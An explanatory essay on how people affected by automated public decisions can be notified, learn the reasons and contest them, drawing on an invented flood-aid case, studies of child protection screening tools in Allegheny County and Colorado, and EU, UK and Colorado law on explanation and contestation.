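# How affected people can understand and contest automated public decisions

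## Automated public decisions and the people who can question them

Public bodies and aid agencies use computer systems to help decide who receives money, whom to investigate and who must stay at home. An automated decision is a decision about a person that such a system makes, or shapes so strongly that its output usually stands. Some systems apply a formula that officials wrote, while others use a statistical model that developers fitted to past records. McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve write in *The governance gap in humanitarian AI* that AI in aid work already determines who gets help, who comes under suspicion and who goes without. The usual safeguard is an official who can overrule the system. Researchers and aid organisations have proposed that the people affected should have a role too, though they differ on what it should be.

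In an invented example, a river floods a district and an aid agency offers the poorest families a monthly cash payment for four months. Mariam registers at a school with her three children. The agency's system looks the family up in a government survey from two years earlier, calculates a need score from the answers and puts every family above a cut-off on the payment list. The survey lists Mariam's husband as a wage earner and the house as having a metal roof. The house still has its roof, but her husband has since died and the flood has buried the family's field. An officer at head office approves a list of eleven thousand names in an afternoon, and Mariam learns by text message that the agency has not selected her family.

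The affected population is everyone whose benefits, freedom or services a system decides on, whether or not they use it. Mariam belongs to that population, although she has never seen the software. The agency also checks for double registration. Mariam lost her phone in the flood and registered with her sister's number. If the check had marked her as a cheat for that, she would have been a false positive, a person the system wrongly flags.

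### Who is in the loop

The officer who approved the list is a human in the loop, meaning an official or operator who reviews a system's output and can overrule it. The term comes from the engineering of supervised machines, such as an autopilot with a pilot watching. In *Society-in-the-Loop*, Rahwan (2017) gives the human two functions. One is to catch and correct misbehaviour, as when a credit system turns down an adult because of a typing error in the age and a clerk spots the error from the applicant's photograph. The other is to be accountable, so that somebody bears the consequences of a mistake and has a reason to prevent it.

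In Mariam's case, the officer can change any line after the scoring and before the payment. But the officer sees only the survey record that the system used, which does not show that her husband is dead, and so has no evidence against the system's output. Even when officers do have such evidence, they may still follow the output, a tendency called automation bias that can further weaken the check. Researchers have looked for this bias in American child protection offices, where staff can overrule a risk score.

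Rahwan's own objection to the human in the loop is that a human controller suits a system whose goals nobody disputes, such as landing a plane safely, but many public systems have disputed goals. For these he proposes society in the loop, which he defines as human in the loop plus a social contract. Under this contract, society must choose between conflicting values, such as security and privacy, and agree which groups benefit and which bear the burdens. No operator can settle these matters by checking outputs. For the flooded district, one such choice is how many needy families the agency may miss in order to keep better-off families off the list.

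Here, citizens act through elections, opinion polls, civil society groups and the press. They set the goals, judge the results and can replace the people in charge, but they do not decide Mariam's case. Rahwan compares their role to public feedback on legislation, which is much slower than an operator's corrections.

Rahwan openly discusses the weak spot, which is how to find out what society wants. He cites the journalist Walter Lippmann's warning that lay people cannot inform themselves about every policy, and replies that experts can supply facts but cannot dictate values. One tool he describes is an online survey about dilemmas for driverless cars, which had collected over 30 million decisions. Shen, Cabrera and colleagues (2020), in *Public(s)-in-the-Loop*, object to adding up individual preferences in this way. They start from several publics with competing interests and want those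 publics to argue with one another, even if they reach no consensus. Their example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Decision-makers may care most about its accuracy, and defendants about how often it wrongly marks someone as dangerous. A majority vote would hide that conflict. It would also hide Mariam's, since people who will never need the payment can outvote her whole district. If the agency is foreign, she may have no vote over it.

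In *Community-in-the-loop*, McElhinney uses the title phrase to mean that people affected by a crisis help design, deploy and oversee the AI systems that bear on their lives. McElhinney, who directs the CDAC Network, an alliance that works on communication with communities in crises, points out that a human in the loop may be only a technical adviser at headquarters. If the agency had followed her proposal, families from the district would have seen the formula before the first payment round, and someone could have mentioned that metal roofs are cheap there. Later the same families could have checked who was missing from the list.

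The stage at which communities should take part and the people who should be involved are clear, then, but how much power they should have is less clear. McElhinney wants communities to go beyond consultation and have influence over a system's architecture and its red lines, the uses that an agency rules out in advance. This influence still falls short of a veto. Vinck and Pham (2026), in *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model*, ask the harder question of who can refuse AI that agencies deploy in the name of people in crisis. An agency could hold a monthly meeting, ignore the advice it receives and still describe the result as "community in the loop". Members of a community can also have conflicting interests. When the budget is fixed, giving Mariam a place on the list means another family loses theirs, so the competing publics that Shen and colleagues describe can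 exist within a single village.

### Knowing, understanding and contesting

All these roles concern the system as a whole or the official who runs it. Mariam, with her text message, needs something more immediate. In *SAFE AI Framework*, a set of governance rules for aid agencies, McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues distinguish three things people in her position should be able to do: know when automation is used, learn how it reaches decisions, and contest those decisions.

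Notice means telling people that an automated system is involved in a decision about them. Mariam's message did not include notice, so she may think a local official dislikes her and spend a week pleading with him, though he had no part in the decision.

*Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) divides understanding into a description of how a system works and a justification of its norms and its use. The distinction came from interviews with 14 experts on the regulation and design of AI, who discussed a French system for detecting welfare fraud from the standpoint of a claimant it had flagged. A description would lead Mariam to the dead man's wage, but only a justification would help her judge whether a roof ought to count.

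Counterfactual explanations, a popular form of description, state what would have had to be different for the system to decide otherwise. Suppose the agency writes that the family would have qualified with no wage earner. Mariam sees the mistake at once. But it may also be true that the family would have qualified with a thatched roof, and if the agency tells her that instead, she learns nothing about the wage. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, work through a similar case, in which a bank turns down a mortgage applicant because of an outdated debt record. Many counterfactuals are true of any one decision, so an institution with something to hide can choose a harmless one. Huang and Grote suggest letting people put several queries of their own to the model with a case worker's help, which costs money and raises privacy problems. For plain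 errors in the data, they recommend the much simpler step of showing people their record and asking whether it is right.

To contest a decision is to demand that the responsible body reconsider it, or the rule behind it, and undo it if it is wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish this from what computer scientists call recourse, which presumes that the decision is right and shows people how to change their circumstances. Advising Mariam to replace her roof with thatch, for example, would be recourse. Contesting starts from the possibility that the decision is wrong.

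Scholars disagree about how much the word contestability should cover. Huang and Grote define it narrowly, as the provision of information that a person can use "as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked". They count correction, review and a rerun as forms of revocation. The information has to show a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, though overturning the decision may require more. For simplicity, they assume that no human takes part in the original decision, because otherwise the person contesting it would also have to find out how the official interpreted the system's advice.

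Huang and Grote contrast this with a broad definition from design research, in which contestability keeps human intervention possible within "a procedural relationship between decision-subjects and human controllers". Contestability in this sense is ongoing and covers both how the system is designed and whether it should be used at all. They prefer to treat that last question separately, as one of justification, because the information that would justify a model for a whole population may be of little use to one person with a grievance.

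The narrow definition has the advantage that one can test it against a single letter by checking whether the letter contains enough to start a review. Its limit is that Mariam could have a perfect printout of the faulty record and still find nobody at the agency whose job is to read it. Huang and Grote acknowledge that contesting also depends on background conditions such as legal safeguards. Someone in Mariam's position needs both the information and the standing arrangement. The central part of that arrangement is human review, in which a person with the authority to change a contested decision looks at it afresh. The officer at head office did not provide such a review, because that officer approved the list before hearing from Mariam.

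### One family's result or everyone's rule

A case-level challenge is a claim that the system got one person's facts or result wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues offer a notation that shows where such errors arise. In it, *y* is 1 if a family is in need and 0 if it is not. The agency cannot observe *y*, so it looks at features *x*, such as earners and roofing, and intends to pay whenever the probability of need given those features, *p*(*x*), exceeds a threshold *t*. But it has only a stored record *x′* and an estimated model *p′*, so it actually pays if *p′*(*x′*) > *t*.

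Three kinds of evidence can overturn a refusal on the agency's own terms:

- The record is wrong, so that *x′* differs from *x*. The husband's wage is an error of this kind.
- Other models with equally good support give the family a different result, which makes the refusal depend on an arbitrary choice of model.
- Facts outside *x* settle the matter, such as a nurse's report that the children are starving.

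None of this concerns the threshold or what the agency counts as need. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside disputes over the decision-maker's own norms. Those disputes are rule-level challenges, which are claims that the criterion, model or use of the system is wrong for everyone it covers. Mariam might argue that a metal roof is no sign of wealth after a flood, that the cut-off is too strict, or that the agency should not score families at all. If the agency only corrects her record, Mariam gets her money, but the formula still counts metal roofs against every other family in the district.

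In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 disputes over AI systems and found that challenges typically began with a concrete harm and widened to the design of the system and the conduct of the organisation behind it. Institutions often prefer to settle the individual harm without addressing these wider issues. In Arkansas, an algorithm set the hours of home care for people on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, and nearly half of the recipients had their hours cut substantially. The state made adjustments for individual plaintiffs but resisted auditing or changing the algorithm. In Idaho, the state called its Medicaid budget formula a trade secret. The plaintiffs argued that they had had no meaningful chance to contest the cuts, and in 2017 they won a court-ordered replacement of the formula. Fourteen years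 after the dispute began, the state had still not fully implemented the replacement.

Pi and colleagues worked from public sources, so their cases are ones that attracted attention. The cases do not include people who read a text message and gave up, and a study of those people might well show worse results.

The experts Schmude and colleagues interviewed also doubted that individual complaints could change a system, and thought collective action, such as a class action, would work better. One expert worried that institutions that handled individual complaints properly would be "submerged by requests and contestation". This is partly a reason to take challenges to the rules seriously, since one change to the roof criterion could spare the agency thousands of separate claims.

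### What an emergency changes

Mariam would have less difficulty in an ordinary year, because the agency would send someone to visit each home before deciding, and the visitor would notice that she had no husband. After the flood, the agency suspends the visits, and she cannot go and ask at the district office because it is under water. The survey is also out of date, since it was done before her husband died and before the flood. McElhinney warns that when money is short, agencies are tempted to run AI over old needs assessments, which can entrench an outdated picture of a community and take the place of talking to the people in it.

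A bad criterion does more harm than an officer who misjudges one family, because it repeats the same misjudgement down the whole list. McElhinney and colleagues add that AI can exclude people silently and across several organisations at once, faster than any existing feedback channel can catch. Delay also does harm. The payments run for four months, so if a review took five, Mariam would learn she was right only after her children had gone hungry.

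Speed is also the best argument for using the system. Visiting eleven thousand homes before the first payment would delay money for everyone, including the families the formula identifies correctly. An agency can pay first and check afterwards if it accepts that some money will go to families who do not qualify. A similar option is harder to find when a decision confines people to their homes, because nobody can give them back the lost days.

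### Five questions for every case

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) proposes judging contestation in practice by whether a person can see how to challenge a decision, obtain a prompt and impartial review, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense. Deadlines should be short and public, an agency's silence should not count as a refusal, and reviewers need access to material about the system when the reasons for an individual decision depend on it. Abiri also wants appeals to inform changes to the rules, and warns that an appeal process that never changes an outcome teaches people that procedure is only for show.

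Adding notice and understanding to the test, and keeping the two levels of challenge separate, gives five questions to ask about any automated public decision.

1. **Whom does the public body tell?** It may inform only those who apply, or everyone whose life the system affects, and it may do so before the decision or after.
2. **What can they learn?** A bare result, the stored record, the formula and the reasons for using it are very different amounts of information.
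3. **What can they challenge?** Mariam may be free to correct her husband's entry and have no way to dispute the roof.
4. **Who decides the challenge, and with what power?** A clerk who can only run the same check again has less power than a reviewer who can order a payment, and a council that gives advice has less than one that can stop the system.
5. **Does the remedy arrive before the harm?** For Mariam, that means within four months.

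## Child protection screening in the United States, where an official can overrule the score

Workers who screen reports of child abuse and neglect in the United States can check the score against the caller's account and the family's records, and they can disregard it. The officer who approved the payment list in Mariam's case had nothing to check the system's output against. If human review of automated decisions can work anywhere in public administration, it should work in child protection screening, and researchers have measured how well it does.

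American agencies receive about four million reports of possible child abuse or neglect a year, concerning a tenth of the country's children, according to *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026). They cannot visit every family. A missed case can end in a child's death, but an investigation can be intrusive and traumatic, and is the first step towards foster care. By 2022, agencies in at least 11 states had introduced algorithmic tools to help staff decide which families to investigate, according to the Associated Press article *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (Pulitzer Center, 2022).

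### From a phone call to a score

The best-known tool is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county around Pittsburgh introduced in August 2016. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the tool's first version worked.

1. A caller tells the county hotline about a child. Some allegations, such as sexual abuse, require an investigation by law. For the others, the call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending an investigator, or to "screen out" and send nobody.
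2. The tool collects county records on everyone connected with the report, including earlier child welfare contact, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health.
3. Two statistical models, which the developers fitted to reports from 2010 to 2014, estimate each child's chance of removal from the home and of a further report.
4. The tool converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20. The worker sees only the highest score across both models and all the children.
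5. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the screen shows a "mandatory screen-in" label. Despite the name, the worker can still screen out the report if a supervisor approves.

After a screen-in, a different social worker visits the family and decides whether to open a case. Disputes about custody go to a family court.

The county switched to a second version of the tool in late 2018, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). By 2022 the tool no longer predicted further reports or used records of welfare payments and food stamps. The American Civil Liberties Union of Florida describes a display that gives a number for some families and only a "High Risk Protocol" or "Low Risk Protocol" label for others. A worker who wants to question the score therefore finds little on the screen to help and has to look elsewhere for reasons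 to doubt it.

### The trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills tested a similar tool in a randomized trial from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties, which they do not name. The tool estimates the chance that the agency will remove a child from home within two years. A score of 1 means a chance below half a percent, a score of 15 means 14 percent, and a score of 20 means 48 percent. The model relies mainly on the household's past contact with the agency and uses no information about the new allegation.

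In this county, a team of about five social workers, including at least one supervisor, meets on weekday mornings to make screening decisions. One person reads out the caller's account, others look up records, and someone, usually the supervisor, opens the tool. The team then discusses the case until everyone agrees. They don't have to consult the score, and no score triggers an investigation.

Grimon and Mills randomly assigned households to two groups. The team opened the same tool for both, but it showed a score for only one group. Households that were reported again stayed in the same group. The sample consisted of 4,681 children. The researchers judged the results using statewide hospital records, which do not depend on what the agency chose to investigate.

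Access to the score reduced hospital admissions for injury by an estimated 21 percent, from about 0.17 to 0.13 per child. This estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). The main measure, an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is statistically significant (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had specified the six kinds in advance, but not how to combine them.

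The teams achieved this by choosing different families to investigate. They screened in about 30 percent of reports with or without the score, and did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they had it. Among the children they screened in, investigators found injuries on about 11 percent when the team had the score and 6 percent when it did not. The teams' discussion notes suggest how their choices improved. With a score, teams wrote more often about custody, the other children in the household and what had changed since earlier reports. Grimon and Mills think the tool spared the teams some of the work of assembling a family's history, which left more attention for the current allegation. The gains came almost entirely from complex cases, such as those whose notes recorded uncertainty.

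The trial also suggests that the score reduces racial disparities in investigations, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Without the score, teams investigated Black children with below-median risk scores 60 percentage points more often than other children with similar scores. With the score, the rates were about the same. However, the sample included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Across all Black children, the investigation rate fell by 13 percentage points, but this estimate is imprecise.

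Grimon and Mills could not directly test whether the county would have done better by letting the score decide, because the law requires an investigation for some allegations and does not permit one for others, whatever the score. They instead calculated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores, using assumptions that favour automation. Teams with the score still did slightly better at preventing harm, but the difference could be due to chance. By the same calculation, automation would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than teams without the score did. Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the algorithm together would outperform automation on both child safety and equal treatment, though the evidence is firmer for equal treatment.

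The study is part of a research programme that one of the tool's developers helps to lead, which is a reason for outside researchers to replicate it. An evaluation of a similar tool in another agency, which Grimon and Mills discuss, was too small to detect effects on children.

### When the score was wrong

In Colorado the tool worked as its developers intended. In Allegheny County, a technical fault let researchers see what workers do when the tool shows them wrong scores. Database queries returned zeros for some records, so some of the scores workers saw were too high or too low. The county told the Associated Press that the fault had lasted more than two years. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the correct scores and compared them with workers' decisions up to the end of 2017.

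After the tool was introduced, workers' decisions moved closer to its scores, while the share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45 percent. They were still good at noticing when a score understated the danger. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, and around 30 percent of the rest. The investigations supported the workers' judgement, with cases opened for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low and for 15 percent of the others in that range.

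Workers corrected much less for scores that were too high. Outside the highest scores, they investigated these families about as often as families with a correct score. At the top of the scale they adjusted somewhat, screening in 57 percent of the reports mistakenly labeled "mandatory", compared with 66 percent of all reports with that label.

So 57 percent of the mistaken labels still ended in an investigation. Not all of these visits were needless, since some callers will have given good grounds for one, and a label counted as mistaken even if the correct score was only just below the cut-off. Still, a worker's power to overrule the system only partly protected parents whom it wrongly flagged. De-Arteaga and colleagues present their results as a case for keeping humans in the loop. The results support that case well on missed danger, but less well on false alarms.

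Workers also reduced the racial disparity that the tool would have produced alone, disagreeing with its scores about a third of the time. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, whose work the Pulitzer Center article reports, found that among children reported for neglect, the tool marked 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children for a "mandatory" investigation. The developers' later analysis found that the tool had no significant effect on the existing racial gap in investigations.

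### The case against relying on officials

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) presents the Allegheny findings as an exception. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, but an agency may be able to escape that restriction by adding a token official. Fourteen stress the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" oversight, though none of the seven defines the word precisely.

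Green first objects that most research finds people unable to do what these policies ask of them. Much of this research concerns automation bias, in which an official fails to act because the system raised no alarm, or acts on a false alarm despite evidence against it. Airline pilots have made both kinds of error. London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system believed them correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. Explanations of the output can make matters worse by leading people to trust a wrong recommendation.

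When officials do overrule a system's advice, they may decide badly. In several American jurisdictions, judges have often overruled recommendations to release defendants before trial, which kept more people in jail. They have also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. A low rate of agreement with an algorithm is therefore weak evidence of good oversight.

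The second objection applies even if officials become much better at the task. Requiring human oversight makes a dubious system look safe to adopt and shifts blame from the people who chose the system to the person operating it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man based on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. Yet the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Allegheny County has answered worries about its tool by pointing to its staff's discretion.

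Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify in writing why the decision suits an algorithm and why this algorithm is trustworthy enough. If officials are to oversee the algorithm, the agency would also need experimental evidence that people can do so, first from lay people in a laboratory and then from practitioners. The public or an elected body would review the justification and could refuse permission. After adoption, the agency would have to keep monitoring how officials oversee the algorithm. Green models the proposal on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

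The Colorado trial provides much of the evidence that Green wants, drawn from real decisions. But it covers only one county, where teams make the decisions and 92 percent of the population is white. An agency that gives the same software to people working alone on a busy hotline could not assume it would get the same result. A trial also cannot replace the second stage, in which the public decides whether it wants such a system.

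### Why officials catch errors in some places

The difference is partly due to child protection workers having information that the model lacked. The Colorado teams knew the current allegation, which was not included in the model's data. Allegheny workers could open the original records and see entries that the faulty queries had turned into zeros. An officer who compares a face with a computer's match has little information beyond the two images. Grimon and Mills suggest that agencies deliberately leave some information out of a model, so that staff know what they have to contribute. This recommendation is unusual in a field that tends to add data, and their trial did not compare models that used more data with models that used less.

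Experience affects how well people use the information, and Allegheny's workers had learned to screen reports before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether recruits who have never worked without a score will read the records as carefully. Their data end too early to answer this, and the protection the study found could weaken as experienced staff leave.

The time available also affects how workers use a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on automated advice under time pressure and when tasks were complex, and they believe that Allegheny's workers benefited from having time to inspect the records. In Colorado, the score helped most in discussions that lasted 15 minutes or more. The officer in Mariam's case did not have time to inspect the records.

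An official's authority to overrule a score is harder to separate from the penalties for doing so. A Colorado team could disregard any score without asking permission or facing professional consequences. In Allegheny, staff needed a supervisor's approval to overrule the highest scores, but not to follow them. Grimon and Mills estimate that requiring the Colorado teams to investigate the highest-scoring children would have brought little further benefit, because teams that had the score were already finding most of the children in danger.

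Fear of blame may discourage workers from overruling a high score, even where the rules allow it. In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022), a child protection worker explains that if a child dies after a worker has set aside a high score, others can point out that the tool gave a warning. A worker who follows a high score and disturbs an innocent family faces no comparable risk. This may be one reason why workers in Allegheny corrected exaggerated scores less than understated ones, though the records of decisions cannot show their motives.

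Case files, authority and long experience are not enough to ensure that officials overrule scores well. Judges have all three, and many in Green's survey still overruled the scores in harmful ways. Members of the Colorado teams had to persuade one another, which may have helped. Grimon and Mills found that some gains in equal treatment were larger when teams had more people, but they did not assign team sizes at random.

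Given this evidence, the European Union's approach seems inadequate. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias, but a warning on the screen does not give workers more time or permission to disagree. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the causes also lie in the organisation and work setting, which the software provider does not control.

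### What families know

Parents have no part in any of these decisions. In the Colorado county, when the team screens out a report, the family often never learns that anyone reported them. If an investigator does come, they normally haven't seen the score either.

As of 2022, families in Allegheny County and their lawyers could not see the scores. Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh lawyer who defends parents, told reporters for the Pulitzer Center that many people did not know the tool existed. Clients asked her whether the county was watching them because they had used public assistance, and she could not tell them. When a judge once demanded a family's score, the county resisted, saying it did not want the number to influence the proceedings.

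Officials gave two further reasons for keeping scores secret. The manager of the call screeners was torn about disclosure because the tool is complex. Erin Dalton, the director of the county's human services department, feared that parents who saw their scores might stop seeking help, because the tool calculates scores from records of contact with public services. Her concern is serious, but it is an odd argument for secrecy. In workshops held by Stapleton and colleagues, parents and workers said that people already hide their difficulties because those who have more contact with services are reported more often. If the use of these records deters people from seeking help, hiding the score will not prevent that.

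Agencies have differed on whether to tell families their scores. In 2022, officials in Larimer County, Colorado, planned to share scores with families if the county adopted its tool, and one manager said withholding them would be unethical. Douglas County, also in Colorado, said it would give a family its score on request. Oregon did not disclose scores from its statewide tool. These differences suggest that secrecy is a policy choice rather than a technical requirement.

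A parent who was shown only a score of 17 would not know whether the tool had confused her with a relative or counted a report that an investigator later found baseless. To challenge the score in her own case, she would need the records behind it and someone with the authority to correct them. Dalton pointed out that a family court hearing has lawyers on both sides, a judge and evidence. But the court considers what investigators found in the home, and it cannot undo the visit that the score helped to bring about.

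Correcting the record would not help a parent whose record is accurate, because the tool can count past events that she cannot change. HRDAG (2023), a group that applies statistics to human rights questions, examined the Allegheny tool with the ACLU and concluded that some of its predictors "offer no means of recourse for families marked by these indicators". One concern was that the tool would permanently flag parents with disabilities. This is a challenge to the tool's rules rather than to one family's record, and the people making it went outside the agency. According to an Associated Press report in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023), lawyers in the US Justice Department's civil rights division had urged people to file formal complaints about possible bias against people with disabilities. Such a complaint may change a tool for everyone, but it takes a parent far more work than telling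 a call worker that an entry is wrong.

### Whether a good reviewer gives families a voice

Arguably, an official who makes better decisions represents the family well enough. The children are also affected, and a small child cannot file an appeal. The Colorado teams appear to have protected some children from serious injury. A parent who is rightly left alone is also better off than one who wins an apology after an investigation. A right to contest would not have produced these large benefits by itself.

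These benefits come from accuracy, though, and the trial shows that an agency can become more accurate without hearing from families. The teams' extra knowledge came from files and callers. Three quarters of the callers were people legally required to report suspicions, such as teachers, police officers and medical staff. Parents gave no account at this stage. There are reasons not to ask them then, since the team has minutes to decide and a warning could give an abuser time to hide evidence, but neither reason applies once the investigation is over. The team's discussion does not count as human review, because nobody has yet had the chance to contest anything.

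Stapleton and colleagues ran seven workshops to hear the views of 35 people who had worked in child protection or been through it, including 14 affected parents. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current predictive models would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. One mother, whose child had gone into foster care, said that parents fighting the agency would now also "have to fight this computer system". The sample was not representative, since the researchers recruited many of the parents through an organisation that trains parent advocates. It also included few people who had been in foster care as children, who might weigh the dangers differently.

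Participants also questioned what the data mean. The head of a private child welfare agency, who had grown up in foster care, argued that six past cases against a family show six times the agency failed to help it. A predictive model counts the same six cases as evidence that the parents may cause harm. A call worker can give this history less weight for one family but cannot change how the model weighs it for others. Participants wanted to use the data to evaluate agencies, caseworkers and the people who make reports. Some also wanted data that would help parents disprove false claims about them.

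An earlier study by Anna Brown and colleagues, summarised by De-Arteaga and colleagues, asked affected communities about algorithms in child welfare. Whether people felt fairly treated depended partly on whether and how the agency communicated risk information to families. General distrust of the system was also a major factor. More accurate decisions by screeners do not remove either concern, and a family that never learns of the score cannot know that screeners overruled it.

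Discretion also lets officials apply their own values. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) shows that officials who apply a system's advice can defeat the goals of those who introduced it, even when they are allowed to change only a limited share of its recommendations. In child protection, one worker may give more weight to avoiding missed cases and another to sparing families needless visits, and parents cannot choose which worker takes the call.

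Green's requirement of public approval would bring such choices into the open, but it would not necessarily give the families control over them, because other voters can outnumber parents under investigation, just as they can outnumber Mariam's district. Participants in the workshops wanted families to share in decisions about policy, data and technology, and some wanted families to lead. In St. Paul, Minnesota, parents and teachers organised against an algorithm meant to predict which children might end up in the juvenile justice system, and blocked it.

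## Legal rights to an explanation and to contest in the EU, the UK and Colorado

The parents and teachers in St. Paul stopped an algorithm by organising against it, but most people cannot do that over a single refusal. European data protection law gives individuals a right to contest an automated decision on their own. The right generally applies only if no official was meaningfully involved in the decision, so a similar rule would not cover most of the families that American child protection offices screen. Colorado's new law does not have this condition, but it limits the right in other ways.

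### Article 22 and the score that counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

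Public bodies usually rely on authorisation by law, in which case Article 22 leaves the authorising law to lay down suitable safeguards. The regulation's preamble lists the right to challenge the decision among these safeguards, but a preamble has less legal force than an article. Someone who loses a benefit may therefore have to look in national law for the right to contest the decision. Even where Article 22(3) applies directly, it offers little guidance on how contesting should work. Freiesleben and colleagues quote two legal scholars who call the right "barely articulated".

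An organisation that only passes a score to somebody else can still be making a "solely" automated decision. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated how likely a loan applicant was to repay, and a lender then turned the applicant down. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and the lender had made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency that knew how the score was calculated would owe applicants no explanation, and the lender would have none to give.

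The ruling suggests that a public body's decision can count as automated even if an official signs it. If caseworkers almost never depart from a fraud score, a court could treat the score as the decision. But the Court gave no figure for how much reliance counts as strong. Workers in Allegheny County disagreed with their tool about a third of the time, and a European court might or might not consider that strong reliance.

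The second ruling concerns the right to an explanation. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people in this position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". On 27 February 2025 the Court ruled that this means an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation is enough. The Court suggested that a company could tell people how far changes in their data would have altered the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

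The Court tied this right to the right to contest, reasoning that people cannot contest a decision effectively without an explanation. The right is weaker on timing, because the GDPR gives organisations a month to respond to a request and lets them take two more months in complex cases. Mariam's flood payments last four months, so a lawful response could reach her when only the last payment is left.

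Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation, which applies even when a decision is not solely automated. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. People who believe such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article does not oblige anyone to reconsider the decision.

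Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had taken effect and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. For systems that assess benefit claims, the new date is 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on the rules in their chapter about which systems are high-risk, so claimants may be unable to use Article 86 before the new date.

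A separate Omnibus proposal, which the European Commission published in November 2025, would reword Article 22 of the GDPR. The article now reads as a prohibition with exceptions. The proposal would instead list the cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed, and would let an organisation automate a decision about a contract even if a person could have made it. It would not change the right to contest in Article 22(3).

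### How a human in the loop can remove the right to contest

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. As Huq explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026), the new Article 22C has required safeguards for significant decisions based solely on automated processing since 5 February 2026. The organisation must inform the people concerned, let them put their case, bring in a human at their request and give them a way to contest the result. These safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the outcome.

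Suppose offices in Leeds and Bristol use the same system, and it recommends refusing an applicant in each. In Leeds the software sends the refusal automatically, while in Bristol an official reads the file, considers the recommendation and agrees with it. Under Article 22C, the applicant in Leeds can demand that a person look at the case again, but the applicant in Bristol cannot, even though a false entry in the file could lead to a wrong refusal in either office.

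There is some logic to limiting Article 22C to decisions made without meaningful human involvement, since a person has already considered the Bristol case but no one has considered the Leeds applicant's. People can also usually ask for a British benefit decision to be reconsidered and then appeal to a tribunal, whether or not it was automated. But the official in Bristol has not heard what the applicant believes is wrong. Under a rule like Article 22C, the parents in Colorado would have had no safeguards because screening teams considered each report carefully.

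The rule also gives agencies a reason to involve an official, since this can free them from four duties. Token approval should not be enough, because the official's involvement must be meaningful and organisations must by law consider how far profiling produced the result. But applicants can rarely find out how long the official spent on their file, and many will not know to ask. According to *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, people are often unaware that organisations are using AI in ways that affect them.

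Huq replies that an older rule of public law covers part of the gap. In 1976 the newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, wanted to keep its selective grammar schools. The education minister ordered it to carry out an earlier plan to abolish them. He doubted that the council could organise the selection of pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The House of Lords found that he had not established whether the council could manage without the teachers. Lord Diplock said that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Lawyers now call this the *Tameside* duty to inquire.

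Huq argues that officials who rely substantially on an AI recommendation must inquire into the system as well as the applicant's circumstances. They need some basis for believing that the system is reliable and suitable for this use, and the more they rely on it, the more thorough the inquiry should be. The law firm Browne Jacobson applies the same duty to the data behind local councils' AI tools, warning that a council may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain the source or quality of the key data.

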